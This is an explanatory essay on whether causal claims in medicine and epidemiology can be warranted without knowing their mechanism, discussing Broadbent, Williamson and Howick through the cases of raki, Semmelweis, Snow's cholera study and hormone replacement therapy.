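# Whether a causal claim can be warranted without knowing its mechanism, and what that means for trusting black-box systems

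## What are the two positions, and what do they mean by "mechanism" and "warranted"?

People often have good evidence that one thing causes another without knowing how. Philosophers of science and epidemiologists disagree about whether such evidence is enough. Some hold that nobody should accept a causal claim until someone has found the mechanism, meaning the parts and activities, or the chain of steps, by which the cause produces its effect. Others think this demand gets in the way of good science. Most of the argument concerns medicine, but a version arises for opaque models, which are machine-learning systems whose route from input to output people cannot follow even with full access to the parameters.

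The philosopher Alex Broadbent gives an everyday example in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011). Raki, a Turkish spirit flavoured with aniseed, is clear in the bottle and goes cloudy when someone adds water. Broadbent knows that the water causes this but not how. Turks knew about the cloudiness for centuries before there was any expert they could rely on to explain it, and Broadbent thinks it absurd to deny that they knew what caused it.

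Chemists can now explain why raki turns milky when water is added. Much of its flavour comes from anethole, an oil that dissolves well in alcohol but hardly at all in water. Undiluted raki contains enough alcohol to keep the oil dissolved. Added water draws the alcohol away, because alcohol is much more strongly attracted to water than to the oil, and the oil separates at once into droplets roughly a thousandth of a millimetre across, as *Experimental and Theoretical Bulk Phase Diagram and Interfacial Tension of Ouzo* (2024) describes for raki's Greek relative. The droplets scatter light, which makes the drink look milky. This effect is called spontaneous emulsification and was first reported in 1878, in work on bile salts. According to *Culinary fluid mechanics and other currents in food science* (2022), evaporating alcohol can also trigger it. A drinker who knew the effect of adding water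 but not the mechanism would have had no reason to expect this.

But raki is an easy case, because a drinker can add water to one glass and not another, see the result in seconds, and repeat the test. It is harder to test whether smoking causes lung cancer, because the cancer takes decades to appear, many smokers never get it, and investigators can't ethically make people smoke.

### Causal claims and the studies behind them

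Almost all the causal claims epidemiologists make are general, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A general claim is about kinds of events that recur, while a single-case claim, such as "smoking caused Jones's cancer", is about one occasion. General claims in epidemiology allow exceptions, so smokers who stay healthy and non-smokers who get lung cancer don't refute the claim about smoking.

The usual difficulty in testing such claims is the confounder. This is a variable related to both the supposed cause and the effect, such as a common cause, that can make them vary together when neither causes the other. The *Glossary* from NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, gives an example. Suppose people who exercise have less heart disease than people who do not, but the two groups also differ in age. The difference in disease might then come from age rather than exercise.

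*Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson 2019) uses probability to define what researchers have to show. Let A be the supposed cause, B the effect and C the set of potential confounders. A and B are correlated in the relevant sense if they remain dependent once C is held fixed, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C) for at least some values of the variables. In the exercise example, researchers would compare active and inactive people of the same age and see whether a difference in heart disease remains. The HTA Glossary, a reference work for people who assess health technologies, warns that choosing confounders from observed associations alone may introduce bias, and that the choice requires substantive knowledge of the causes at work. Researchers therefore need to know that age affects the heart, even if they don't know how exercise might protect it.

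Two kinds of study supply most of the evidence. NICE defines an observational study as one in which the investigator observes the natural course of events, for instance by following smokers and non-smokers and recording who falls ill. In a randomised controlled trial, the investigator assigns people to groups by chance, gives one group the treatment and the other an alternative, a dummy treatment or nothing, and then compares the outcomes statistically. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, no trait, measured or not, can systematically affect which group a person joins. The groups can still differ by chance, especially in small trials. Neither design requires the investigator to know how the treatment works.

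### Two accounts of mechanism

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes asking for a mechanism as asking for at least some of the detail between cause and effect. Philosophers have given two main accounts of what that detail is.

*Mechanisms* (Glennan, 2010) describes a mechanism as a complex system that produces some behaviour through the interaction of its parts. Its model case is the toilet, whose valves, levers and floats sit in a stable arrangement, so it flushes the same way each time. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) puts more emphasis on what the parts do. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its example is signalling between nerve cells. One neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind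 to receptors on the next neuron, changing its electrical state. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Raki fits this definition well enough, with water, alcohol and oil as the entities, and mixing, separating and scattering as the activities.

On the other account, a mechanism is a continuous process that carries something from cause to effect. Salmon (2000), in *Causation*, uses the example of a child who hits a baseball through a window. The flying ball is the causal connection between the bat and the broken glass because it transmits momentum and energy from one to the other. If the child shouts "Oh, no!" and the sound reaches the pane with the ball, the sound also carries momentum, but far too little to break the glass. A shadow sliding along a wall transmits no such quantity, and Salmon classes it as a pseudo-process. An earlier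 version of the theory used marks instead of physical quantities. Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, illustrates it with a river. Dye poured in upstream colours the water downstream, so the flow is a causal process. Williamson's medical example is the lead that carries an electrical signal from a pacemaker to the heart.

The accounts cover different things. Glennan grants that the baseball case involves no system for breaking windows, since the bat, ball and pane came together only once. Many philosophers have since adopted a "minimal" definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives as entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition drops the requirement of regularity and so includes mechanisms that work only once. Williamson also accepts both kinds, as well as mixtures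 of them. For example, a pacemaker and the heart are both systems, and the signal along the lead is a process joining them. The choice between accounts does not matter much for the question of evidence, because an investigator who has found either kind of mechanism has found what lies between the cause and the effect.

It is harder to say how much of the mechanism an investigator must find. Machamer and colleagues describe a mechanism as a series of stages, A→B→C, and hold that a complete description leaves no arrow unexplained. Few mechanisms are fully known by that standard. The explanation of raki in terms of oil droplets would satisfy most people, but researchers are still working out the finer steps. *Uncovering the nanoscopic phase behavior of ternary solutions* (2025), for example, reports how dissolved salts change the way the droplets form. Anyone who insists on "identifying the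 mechanism" therefore needs to explain when a partial description is enough.

### Knowing that, knowing how, and having warrant

Knowing that water makes raki cloudy is different from knowing that some mechanism links the water to the cloudiness, and both are different from knowing what that mechanism is. A person can know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is, just as Broadbent knows that something holds the floor up without knowing what. Williamson relies on this distinction to defend the Russo-Williamson thesis, according to which establishing a cause in medicine normally requires establishing both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism, but not the mechanism's details.

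Whether someone can know that A causes B without knowing that a mechanism links them depends partly on what "A causes B" means. Broadbent reads general causal claims in epidemiology as claims that a mechanism exists. On his reading, "smoking causes lung cancer" means that some mechanism, known or unknown, connects the two and is responsible for the association between them, so to know that smoking causes lung cancer is to know that such a mechanism exists. Glennan discusses James Woodward's view, on which the claim means, roughly, that changing whether particular people smoke would change whether they get cancer. This meaning doesn't include anything about what happens in between. Williamson adds a type of case that looks awkward for Broadbent's reading. If failing to treat a patient causes a blood clot, the cause is an absence, and a mechanism cannot link an absence to anything.

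Even if Broadbent is right that a causal claim means that some mechanism connects cause and effect, people could be justified in accepting the claim without finding that mechanism. Comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, for example, might be the entire basis for the claim that some mechanism connects smoking with lung cancer. Broadbent thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing what causal claims mean with what justifies them. Broadbent accepts the mechanistic reading of causal claims but rejects the rule that investigators must identify a mechanism before they infer a cause.

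A claim is warranted when the evidence supports it well enough for people to accept it, whether or not it later proves true. A lucky guess is unwarranted even though it is true. Williamson observes that we can sensibly say researchers had established stress as the principal cause of stomach ulcers, even though later work showed it was not. Broadbent makes the same distinction about a study of genes and obesity in British children. Repeating the study on American children would show whether its result holds for them, but not whether anyone had been warranted in extending it to them beforehand.

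Neither "mechanism" nor "warranted" has a numerical threshold. Williamson calls a causal claim "established" only when we can be confident that it is true and that further evidence will not call it into question. Williamson distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. A doctor may reasonably start a cheap treatment whose effectiveness nobody has established if doing nothing could have serious consequences. So two people can agree about all the evidence, and even about what to do, and still disagree about whether the causal claim is warranted.

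### The mechanistic stance and the black box stance

Broadbent defines the mechanistic stance as the view that a causal inference is "warranted if and only if" investigators have identified the mechanism behind the association. The black box stance is that epidemiologists need not worry about mechanisms and "can and should make causal inferences on the basis of their evidence", which in practice means evidence of association. Both are positions on when to infer a cause. Holding the mechanistic stance doesn't require believing that the ultimate purpose of epidemiology is to find mechanisms, and supporters of the black box stance may still be glad to learn the mechanism later.

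Broadbent doubts that any epidemiologist holds either stance outright. Broadbent simplified both from tendencies in what epidemiologists write about their methods, so that readers can examine each clearly. One can also take a position between them, denying that a mechanism is required but still counting knowledge of one as valuable evidence. Glennan, for example, calls the discovery of a mechanism the "gold standard" for establishing causal connections, but grants that investigators often establish a cause with reasonable certainty while knowing nothing about the mechanism.

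Michael Marmot's work on social status and health leans towards the mechanistic side. His Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, whose needs for food, water and shelter were amply met, and found evidence of a causal link between their status and their health. Marmot and other researchers repeated the work in other populations, but they also put considerable effort into finding out how status could affect the body. A chapter by Eric Brunner and Marmot describes plausible mechanisms, then presents human and animal evidence that social organisation can influence biology. Broadbent takes this as a sign that mechanisms help to establish the causal claim, as well as satisfying curiosity. That seems a fair reading of the strategy, but it does not show that Marmot would have thought the claim unwarranted without known mechanisms, and Broadbent does not say so.

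Richard Doll and Richard Peto lean the other way. In a 1981 report for the US government on the causes of cancer, they argued that careful analysis of epidemiological evidence could identify many environmental causes of the disease. Peto later wrote of treating diseases as "black boxes", where the investigator studies what goes in, such as tobacco smoke, and what comes out, such as tumours, and leaves the biology in between to others. This approach has practical appeal because, if the evidence already shows that an exposure causes cancer, waiting for laboratory scientists to explain how may lead to more deaths.

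The "if and only if" in the mechanistic stance combines two claims that need separate arguments. The necessity claim is that no causal inference is warranted without an identified mechanism. Its supporters reason that associations across a population must arise from processes in people's bodies and surroundings, so an association that nobody can trace to such processes remains mysterious. In a more lenient version, the mechanism may be identified late, and the causal claim loses credibility only as years pass without one. The sufficiency claim is that an identified mechanism is enough to warrant the inference. The argument for it is almost purely logical, since showing how A causes B also shows that A causes B. But this holds only for the mechanism that actually produces the effect. A way in which stress could damage health may not be what is making a given group of people ill.

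Someone can accept either claim, necessity or sufficiency, and reject the other. The raki drinkers are a counterexample only to necessity, because they seem to have had ample warrant without knowing the mechanism. A counterexample to sufficiency would be a case in which investigators had correctly identified the mechanism but still lacked warrant for the causal claim.

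## Must we know the mechanism before we accept a causal claim?

The main argument for requiring a mechanism is that associations across a population must come from what happens to individual people. If a district with dirty water has more cholera than a district with clean water, something must be happening to individual residents to produce the difference. Until someone finds out what, the association could have some source other than the supposed cause. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives the example that areas with more storks might also have more births. Part of the reason nobody thinks storks cause births is that nobody can see how they could.

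In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent rejects the demand for a mechanism, but first gives two more arguments for it. Epidemiologists seldom infer a cause from a single study, and they become more confident when a second study, on different people, finds the same association. This makes sense if they are looking for mechanisms. One mechanism at work in both groups is a more likely explanation than two unrelated ones, so the second study adds to the evidence that some mechanism lay behind the first result. Broadbent's other argument is that anyone can tell whether a researcher has proposed a mechanism, while it is much harder to judge from a published paper whether a study's methods were sound, and may be impossible if the paper leaves things out. A laboratory can also sometimes test a proposed mechanism more easily than anyone can repeat a large observational study.

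Broadbent's first reply to the rule is that a mechanism can exist before anyone has found it, so failure to find one may reflect only the state of the science. By ruling out chance and confounding, investigators can also have excellent grounds for believing in a causal link without knowing how the cause produces the effect. Researchers often work in the opposite order from the one the rule requires. They first establish that A causes B, which gives them a reason to look for the mechanism and some idea of where to look.

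He also thinks the rule has a bad effect on people who follow it. It requires them to find mechanisms but gives no method for doing so, so in practice they favour hypotheses that fit the mechanisms they already believe in. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example from 1861. To illustrate an inference he thought ridiculous, a commentator named Cheever described a traveller who catches typhus on an emigrant ship and attributes it to the vermin on the sick passengers' bodies, but body lice do spread typhus.

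### Childbed fever in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis was an assistant at the Vienna maternity hospital, which had two clinics. From 1840, medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for 24 hours at a time, so a woman's clinic depended mainly on when she arrived. Yet women died far more often in the first clinic, and Semmelweis traced the extra deaths to childbed fever, an illness that follows childbirth. The counts below come from his account, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (excerpts reprinted 2008).

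| Period | Deaths in first clinic (medical students) | Deaths in second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 (chlorine washing from mid-May) | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 (chlorine washing all year) | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The percentages are calculated from the counts, and some differ from those Semmelweis printed, such as his average of 3.38% for the second clinic in 1841–46. The true gap between the clinics before 1847 was probably wider than the table shows, because in bad periods the first clinic sent its sick patients to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths as its own.

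Official commissions blamed various local conditions for the deaths, but the changes they prompted did not close the gap. Semmelweis tried copying the second clinic, even having women give birth lying on their sides as the midwives did. Then, in March 1847, he learned that Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. The damage in Kolletschka's body matched what Semmelweis had seen in mothers with childbed fever. Medical students and their teachers regularly handled corpses and then examined women in labour, whereas midwives had much less contact with corpses. Semmelweis concluded that particles from the corpses stayed on the examiners' hands even after they had washed with soap. From the middle of May he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients. There were 36 deaths in 294 deliveries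 in May (12.2%) and 56 in 1,841 from June to December (3.0%).

These figures are strong evidence, though slightly weaker than Semmelweis claimed. He wrote that mortality in those seven months was below the second clinic's, but the second clinic lost only about 1% of its patients in 1847. The second clinic's rate had also fallen since 1846, so something besides the washing may have helped in both places. The comparison between the clinics is better evidence. In 1846 the first clinic's death rate was more than 8 percentage points higher than the second's, and by 1848 the difference had disappeared.

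Semmelweis kept changing his ideas about the mechanism during this time. In October 1847 examiners washed with soap alone after seeing a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus, and eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. He decided that matter from living patients could also cause the disease. The next month he blamed vapours from a patient's diseased knee for another cluster of deaths, and decided that the disease could also spread through the air. His underlying theory was that decaying animal matter entered the patient's blood and made it decompose. Doctors now attribute childbed fever to bacteria.

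Broadbent builds his argument on that error. Modern readers reject Semmelweis's account of the mechanism, so it can't be among their reasons for believing that disinfecting hands saved lives. They believe it because of the comparisons, so they must think the comparisons provide enough warrant. A defender of the mechanistic stance could reply that Semmelweis had part of the mechanism right, since hands were carrying something harmful that chlorine destroyed. But much of his evidence for this part was the difference between the clinics and the effect of washing, which is the same evidence that supports the causal claim. It also did not satisfy his critics. According to Broadbent, the main reason doctors and officials gave for resisting was that he had no plausible mechanism.

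The doctors who dismissed Semmelweis certainly did ask for a mechanism, but that leaves open whether they were right to. Broadbent imagines that nobody ever developed the germ theory of disease, but evidence that disinfection works kept accumulating. The mechanistic stance implies that doctors today would then still be entitled to dismiss Semmelweis, however many hospitals had repeated his result, which is hard to believe.

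### Cholera in London

John Snow, a London doctor, argued that people caught cholera by swallowing matter from the bowels of other cholera patients, often in drinking water. Most of his contemporaries blamed bad air, or "miasma". An epidemic in 1854 gave him an unusually good chance to test his view, because two companies supplied water to many of the same districts south of the Thames. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew water from the river at Battersea, where it contained London's sewage. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its source upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the sewage. Snow inquired from house to house which company supplied the homes where people had died, and used the amount of salt in the water to tell the two supplies apart.

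The data-science text *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* reproduces his results. Southwark and Vauxhall, whose water contained sewage, supplied 40,046 houses, in which 1,263 people died of cholera, or 315 per 10,000 houses. Lambeth supplied 26,107 houses, with 98 deaths, or 37 per 10,000. The rate for Southwark and Vauxhall was more than eight times Lambeth's. Snow maintained that, apart from their water, the two groups of customers did not differ in any relevant way. The rest of London, with 1,422 deaths in 256,423 houses, had a rate much closer to Lambeth's.

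Snow also compared the 1854 epidemic with the one in 1849, before Lambeth moved its water source. *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) lists the deaths by sub-district. In the twelve that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458. In the sixteen that both companies supplied, deaths fell from 3,905 to 2,547, and they fell most where Snow knew Lambeth's water was most common. Some of those places were very poor, with dirty, narrow streets or foul-smelling factories that people had often blamed for cholera.

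The Board of Health was not persuaded. *A rivalry of foulness*, a history of the official and unofficial investigations, recounts that the Board collected a great deal of information and decided that air was more to blame than water. One of the Board's investigators had seen tiny "vibriones" in the stools of cholera patients, and concluded later in life that they had been the cholera bacteria. The Board had a possible clue to the mechanism, but did not take it as support for Snow.

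In *Changing images of John Snow in the history of epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke (2001) argues that Snow had a mechanism in mind before he made his famous observations of cholera. Snow already believed that the disease was contagious and that small amounts of living, self-copying matter spread it. He blamed drinking water in the first edition of his book, in 1849, on much weaker evidence. Vandenbroucke even thinks that Snow bent his early anecdotes to fit, and notes that his second edition emphasises the first part of the 1854 epidemic, when the link with water was clearest. On this account, Snow was not a black-box epidemiologist, even though he found the cause of cholera decades before anyone knew about the bacterium, and his work can't show that observing associations is enough to warrant a causal claim.

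Broadbent answers that Vandenbroucke has explained how Snow came to his hypothesis, whereas the dispute is about what justifies it. Later evidence can warrant a hypothesis that began as a prejudice. This seems right as far as it goes, but Broadbent's next argument is less convincing. He says that Snow, like Semmelweis, was wrong about the mechanism, so the mechanism can't be part of our warrant for Snow's conclusion. This argument works much better for Semmelweis than for Snow. Snow reasoned that cholera begins in the gut, so the poison must enter by the mouth, and that the loss of water from the blood accounts for the later symptoms. He thought that the poison multiplied in the stomach and bowels and had a structure that was "most likely that of a cell". Although he did not know which organism it was or how it made the gut lose fluid, his account is close to the modern view.

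Snow's own book contains a better answer to Vandenbroucke. Snow says that he first worked out how cholera spreads from its pathology, meaning its effects on the body, but he believes that his other evidence is enough to prove the point "independently of the pathology of the disease". So he had a mechanism but did not think his case depended on it. A reader who ignored his theory of the gut would still have to explain why customers of one company died at eight times the rate of their neighbours. Richard Doll's *Proof of Causality* (2002) likewise lists Snow's work among the examples of proof beyond reasonable doubt from epidemiological evidence alone, together with the findings that arsenic, alcohol and wood dust cause cancer. Doll adds that proof is easier to reach with laboratory evidence as well.

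Vandenbroucke does establish that a guess about the mechanism can be very useful before the evidence is collected. Someone who thought cholera travelled through the air would have had little reason to ask who supplied the water.

### Does the demand for mechanisms ever stop?

Broadbent also argues that the demand defeats itself if it applies to every causal claim. A mechanism consists of causal links. In Snow's account, dirty water carries cholera matter into the gut, the matter multiplies there, fluid leaves the blood, and the thickened blood circulates badly. Each step is a causal claim. If nobody may accept a causal claim before identifying its mechanism, each of these steps needs a mechanism too, and so does each step within those. If the search never ends, nobody gets the warrant they were looking for. If it ends at links that have no underlying mechanism, the rule forbids anyone to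 accept those links, and they can't support the claims built on them. Either way, nobody can know that one thing causes another.

Broadbent rejects the obvious reply that the demand for a mechanism can stop at some level. Scientists do not usually ask a biologist who has traced a disease to a particular molecule to explain the physics too, so perhaps a known mechanism can warrant a causal claim even if some links inside it remain unexplained. Broadbent objects that this breaks the rule it is supposed to save. The rule forbids treating an unexplained link as causal, so for all anyone knows, the supposed mechanism might be "a coincidental dance of its parts".

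This argument answers someone who keeps the rule but stops applying it. A defender could limit the rule instead, so that claims about populations need a mechanism but claims about things like molecules in a test tube do not. Broadbent admits that the demand for a mechanism might survive in a limited field such as epidemiology, and relies on the historical cases to show that it fails there too. A limited rule also needs a reason for treating the two kinds of claim differently. One possible reason is that laboratory scientists can watch causes at work, whereas epidemiologists see only associations.

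Rothman and Greenland deny that there is any such difference. They argue that even the most careful dissection of a mechanism gives an investigator only more associations, on a finer scale. Laboratory evidence is often stronger, but they attribute this to the experimenter's control over the conditions rather than to the finer scale. If they are right, whatever excuses a laboratory experiment from the demand for a mechanism also excuses a well-controlled experiment on patients. The demand would then apply only to poorly controlled studies, and researchers could address the worry behind it either by improving the controls or by finding a mechanism.

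The body processes every drug that a patient swallows, and Howick points out that biochemists do not fully understand how. One standard chart of metabolism has 49 explanatory notes, and according to at least one of them, the order of two steps is still unknown. If doctors had to understand every step in the mechanism before accepting that a drug works, they could not accept that any pill works.

### Why random assignment works without a mechanism

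An invented example shows how a well-controlled experiment can take the place of a known mechanism. Suppose that 80% of patients with a mild form of a disease recover, and 40% of patients with a severe form, whatever they take. A new drug does nothing at all. Doctors happen to give it mostly to mild cases, so four-fifths of the treated patients are mild, compared with one-fifth of the untreated. The recovery rates are then:

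- treated: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%
- untreated: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

The useless drug appears to add 24 percentage points. Severity is the confounder here.

If researchers have recorded how ill each patient was, they can compare mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe cases. The apparent benefit disappears because, within each group, treated and untreated patients recover at the same rate. But this method works only for confounders that somebody has thought of and measured.

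Random assignment doesn't have this limitation. A group's recovery rate is 40% plus 40% times its share of mild cases, so the false benefit is 40% times the difference between the two groups' shares, which is 40% × (0.8 − 0.2) = 24 points in the example. When chance decides who gets the drug, the expected difference in shares is zero, so the expected false benefit is zero too. If half of all the patients have mild cases, about 60% of each group should recover. The same reasoning holds for every other trait the patients had when the trial began, measured or not.

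The groups may still differ by luck, and how much depends on their size. With 200 patients in each group, a gap of about 5 percentage points between the recovery rates would be unremarkable even if the drug did nothing. With 2,000 in each, the typical gap shrinks to about 1.5 points. Statisticians can work this out without knowing what the drug is or what it does in the body. If a large trial finds a gap of 24 points, they can be confident that luck did not produce it.

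Semmelweis had something close to random assignment by accident. A woman's clinic depended mainly on when she arrived, so there was little reason to expect sicker women to end up in the first clinic. Snow's comparison was similar, because customers of the two water companies lived close together.

Williamson lists errors that can still occur after random assignment, such as staff caring for the treated patients or measuring their outcomes differently. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight randomisation deserves. In *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, Worrall (2007) questions the usual reasons for ranking randomised trials above other evidence. But even if Worrall is right, the necessity claim is hard to defend, because it would mean that no study of any design can warrant a causal claim until somebody has identified the mechanism.

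### Treatments that doctors accepted first

Doctors knew the effects of many treatments long before anyone could explain them. Howick reports that people used aspirin for a century before researchers identified how it relieves pain. When he was writing, in 2011, scientists still did not understand general anaesthesia well. They were also unsure how deep brain stimulation works, though doctors were using it to suppress tremors in advanced Parkinson's disease and to treat other movement disorders. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for more than half a century to steady patients' moods, and why it works remains uncertain.

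These examples count against the necessity claim only if the evidence for the treatments was good. Doctors' acceptance does not prove that it was. As Howick himself says, doctors also accepted bloodletting, which was useless or harmful in most cases. The evidence for anaesthesia was plainly good. A patient who inhales the gas stops responding within minutes, sleeps through an operation that would otherwise be agonising, and wakes up afterwards. As with water in raki, the effect is quick, large and easy to repeat, and there is no plausible rival explanation. The effect of lithium is much harder to see in any one patient because moods rise and fall by themselves, so doctors need careful comparisons to establish it.

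A supporter of the mechanistic stance might say that doctors did know something about how these treatments work, such as that anaesthetics reach the brain. But if a description that rough counts as identifying the mechanism, then requiring a mechanism rules out very few causal claims, and Semmelweis had met the requirement by the summer of 1847.

### Hormone replacement therapy

The black box stance can also go badly wrong. Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) gives women oestrogen, sometimes with a second hormone, during and after menopause. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and followed them for at least ten years. The women on HRT had lower death rates from all causes except cancer. Other observational studies gave similar results, HRT seemed to protect against heart disease, and doctors prescribed it widely.

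In 2002 researchers reported a large randomised trial of oestrogen combined with progestin in healthy women past menopause. The women who received the hormones had more coronary heart disease, stroke and breast cancer than the others, even though the hormones had appeared to protect the heart.

In the earlier data, women who did not take HRT were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormone pills can't plausibly prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in where they lived or how much money they had. Howick concedes that it would be circular to declare the trial right simply because it was randomised, but the homicide figures are independent evidence that confounding had distorted the earlier studies.

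Some researchers have tried to reconcile the results by proposing the "timing hypothesis", which is that HRT protects women between 50 and 59, and that the trial missed this because a larger share of its participants were over 60. Many researchers doubt this. Howick argues that even if it is true, the trial showed that HRT is probably harmful for women over 60.

Broadbent counts the episode in favour of the mechanistic stance, because it shows how unreliable causal claims from observational studies can be. But by 1999 scientists already had a mechanism by which oestrogen ought to protect the heart: it lowers blood fats, widens the blood vessels and makes clots less likely. A strict supporter of the stance could reply that this was only a way in which HRT might have worked, and that nobody had identified the mechanism actually operating in these patients. That is true, but doctors in 1999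 had no easy way to tell the difference, and the explanation would have made them more confident in a false claim. A better-controlled comparison corrected the mistake, and it did not require knowing how the hormones act.

Broadbent's case of beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, may be a stronger example for the mechanistic side. They appeared to reduce deaths from heart attack when given around the time of surgery. Later studies found that they raised the overall risk of death, because more patients died of strokes and other conditions. Researchers who know how a drug works often know some of its other effects, so they have a better chance of anticipating such harm. That is a good reason to look for the mechanism, but it does not show that the original claim about heart attacks was unwarranted.

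Broadbent considers whether medicine could keep the demand for a mechanism as a rule that everyone knows is too strict, and make exceptions as a precaution whenever waiting might lead to deaths. He treats this as a last resort, partly because people can be wrong about which choice is the cautious one. Before 2002, a doctor who believed the observational studies would have thought it dangerous to withhold HRT.

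## Must we at least show that some mechanism exists?

Investigators can be warranted in accepting a causal claim before they know the mechanism, but they might still need to show that one exists. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a requirement like this in 2007, and it became known as the Russo-Williamson thesis.

According to Williamson's 2019 restatement of the thesis, to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish that the supposed cause and effect remain correlated when potential confounders are held fixed. They also have to establish that some mechanism links the two and can account for the correlation. They don't have to know how strong the correlation is or how the mechanism works.

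The word "normally" allows exceptions. For example, a mechanism cannot start from an absence, and some causes are not correlated with their effects. Williamson describes an unstable atom that can decay to its ground state through either of two intermediate states. The state it passes through causes it to reach the ground state but doesn't make that more likely, because the atom would otherwise have decayed through the other one.

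Philosophers describe the thesis in two ways. Gillies, in *Causality in Medicine and the Streptomycin Case*, presents it as a demand for two types of evidence: statistics about groups of people, and evidence of mechanism, usually from a laboratory. Williamson asks for two conclusions, which any studies may support, and a single study could support both. Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, credits Phyllis Illari with the point that a good randomised trial is also evidence that a mechanism exists, even if nobody knows its details.

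The difference matters for Broadbent's criticism. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, he takes Russo and Williamson to require that investigators identify the mechanism, and asks whether they are describing how scientists behave or how they ought to behave. If they are only describing behavior, scientists who hold out for a mechanism may be making a mistake. If they are giving a rule, it seems to excuse the doctors who rejected Semmelweis. Williamson intends the thesis both ways, but a rule that requires only showing that a mechanism exists is much easier to defend, because the comparisons between the Vienna clinics might have satisfied it.

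### Why a correlation is not enough

One argument for the thesis is that causation is only one of many possible explanations for an observed correlation between A and B. Williamson lists thirteen, which are in the table below with a few simple illustrations added.

| Explanation | How the correlation arises |
|---|---|
| Causation | A causes B |
| Reverse causation | B causes A |
| Confounding | The study has not adequately controlled for another variable related to both |
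| Performance bias | People in the A group receive different treatment in other ways |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure B differently in the two groups |
| Chance | The sample is too small and the result is a coincidence |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one of them is likely to match A by luck |
| Temporal trends | A and B both increase over time for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV have |
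| Overlapping meaning | A and B are two names for one thing, as "consumption" and "phthisis" are for tuberculosis |
| Parts and wholes | One variable is a component of the other |
| Logical overlap | A is "fever and cough" and B is "cough or rash", so anyone with A must have B |
| Physical laws | The conservation of total energy ties two energy measurements together |
| Mathematical relationships | A and B are the mean and the variance of the same distribution |

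Researchers may infer that a correlation in their sample holds in the whole population when it came from chance or from fishing through the data. They may also be right about the population but wrong to infer a cause, for instance because of a confounder that nobody could have suspected. Williamson thinks evidence about mechanisms helps with both problems. Someone who understands how a disease develops can better judge which variable comes first, which other variables might be confounders, and whether staff are likely to treat the two groups differently. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses whether substances and exposures cause cancer, did not accept that mobile phones do, partly because the evidence of a mechanism was weak.

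This argument shows that we need more than a correlation, but not that we need a mechanism. Wilde (2022) makes this point in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* and adds that evidence of a mechanism can help to exclude the other explanations. But random assignment can also exclude confounding, and a larger sample can exclude chance.

Russo and Williamson fill the gap with their other argument, which starts from how doctors use causal claims. Doctors want to predict what will happen if a patient gives up smoking, and they could not do so unless smoking made a difference to the risk of cancer. They also want to explain why a patient has cancer. On the account Russo and Williamson favour, a medical explanation works by pointing to a mechanism that really exists. A causal claim that can be used for both prediction and explanation therefore implies that there is both a correlation and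 a mechanism. If researchers have established the claim, they must also have established what it implies.

The argument's weak point is its account of explanation. On Woodward's view, for example, a causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed the cause, so "smoking causes cancer" could help explain a patient's illness without implying anything about the steps in between. Broadbent can't raise this objection, because he accepts that causal claims imply mechanisms.

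### How trials can show that a mechanism exists

Clinical studies can sometimes establish that a mechanism exists without any help from the laboratory. Williamson's reasoning works by eliminating the explanations in the table:

1. Enough independent studies of high quality find a large correlation in the same direction. This excludes chance, confounding and differences in how researchers treated or measured the groups.
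2. Other information excludes fishing, temporal trends, and relationships of meaning, logic, mathematics or physical law.
3. Nothing else that researchers know suggests that a suitable mechanism is missing.
4. Only causation and reverse causation remain. Either way, some mechanism links A and B.
5. If A came before B, B cannot have caused A, so A causes B.

This reasoning explains how someone could know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is, though it is not a proof, since the studies could all be misleading. It also answers Howick's proposed counterexamples, such as anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation. If studies of these treatments were good enough to establish that the treatments work, they were also good enough to establish that some mechanism makes them work.

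This defence seems to make the thesis trivial. A supporter of the black box stance could accept nearly every step, because comparisons provide almost all the support for the causal claim and the mechanism appears only near the end, as something the conclusion implies. Researchers who followed the thesis would run good trials and rule out other explanations, as they would have done without it.

Williamson replies that the conditions are "very rarely met in practice". He finds hardly any examples in IARC's evaluations, and suggests mists from strong inorganic acids as one possible case. Researchers usually still have some doubt about confounding or bias, and need evidence about mechanisms from elsewhere to remove it.

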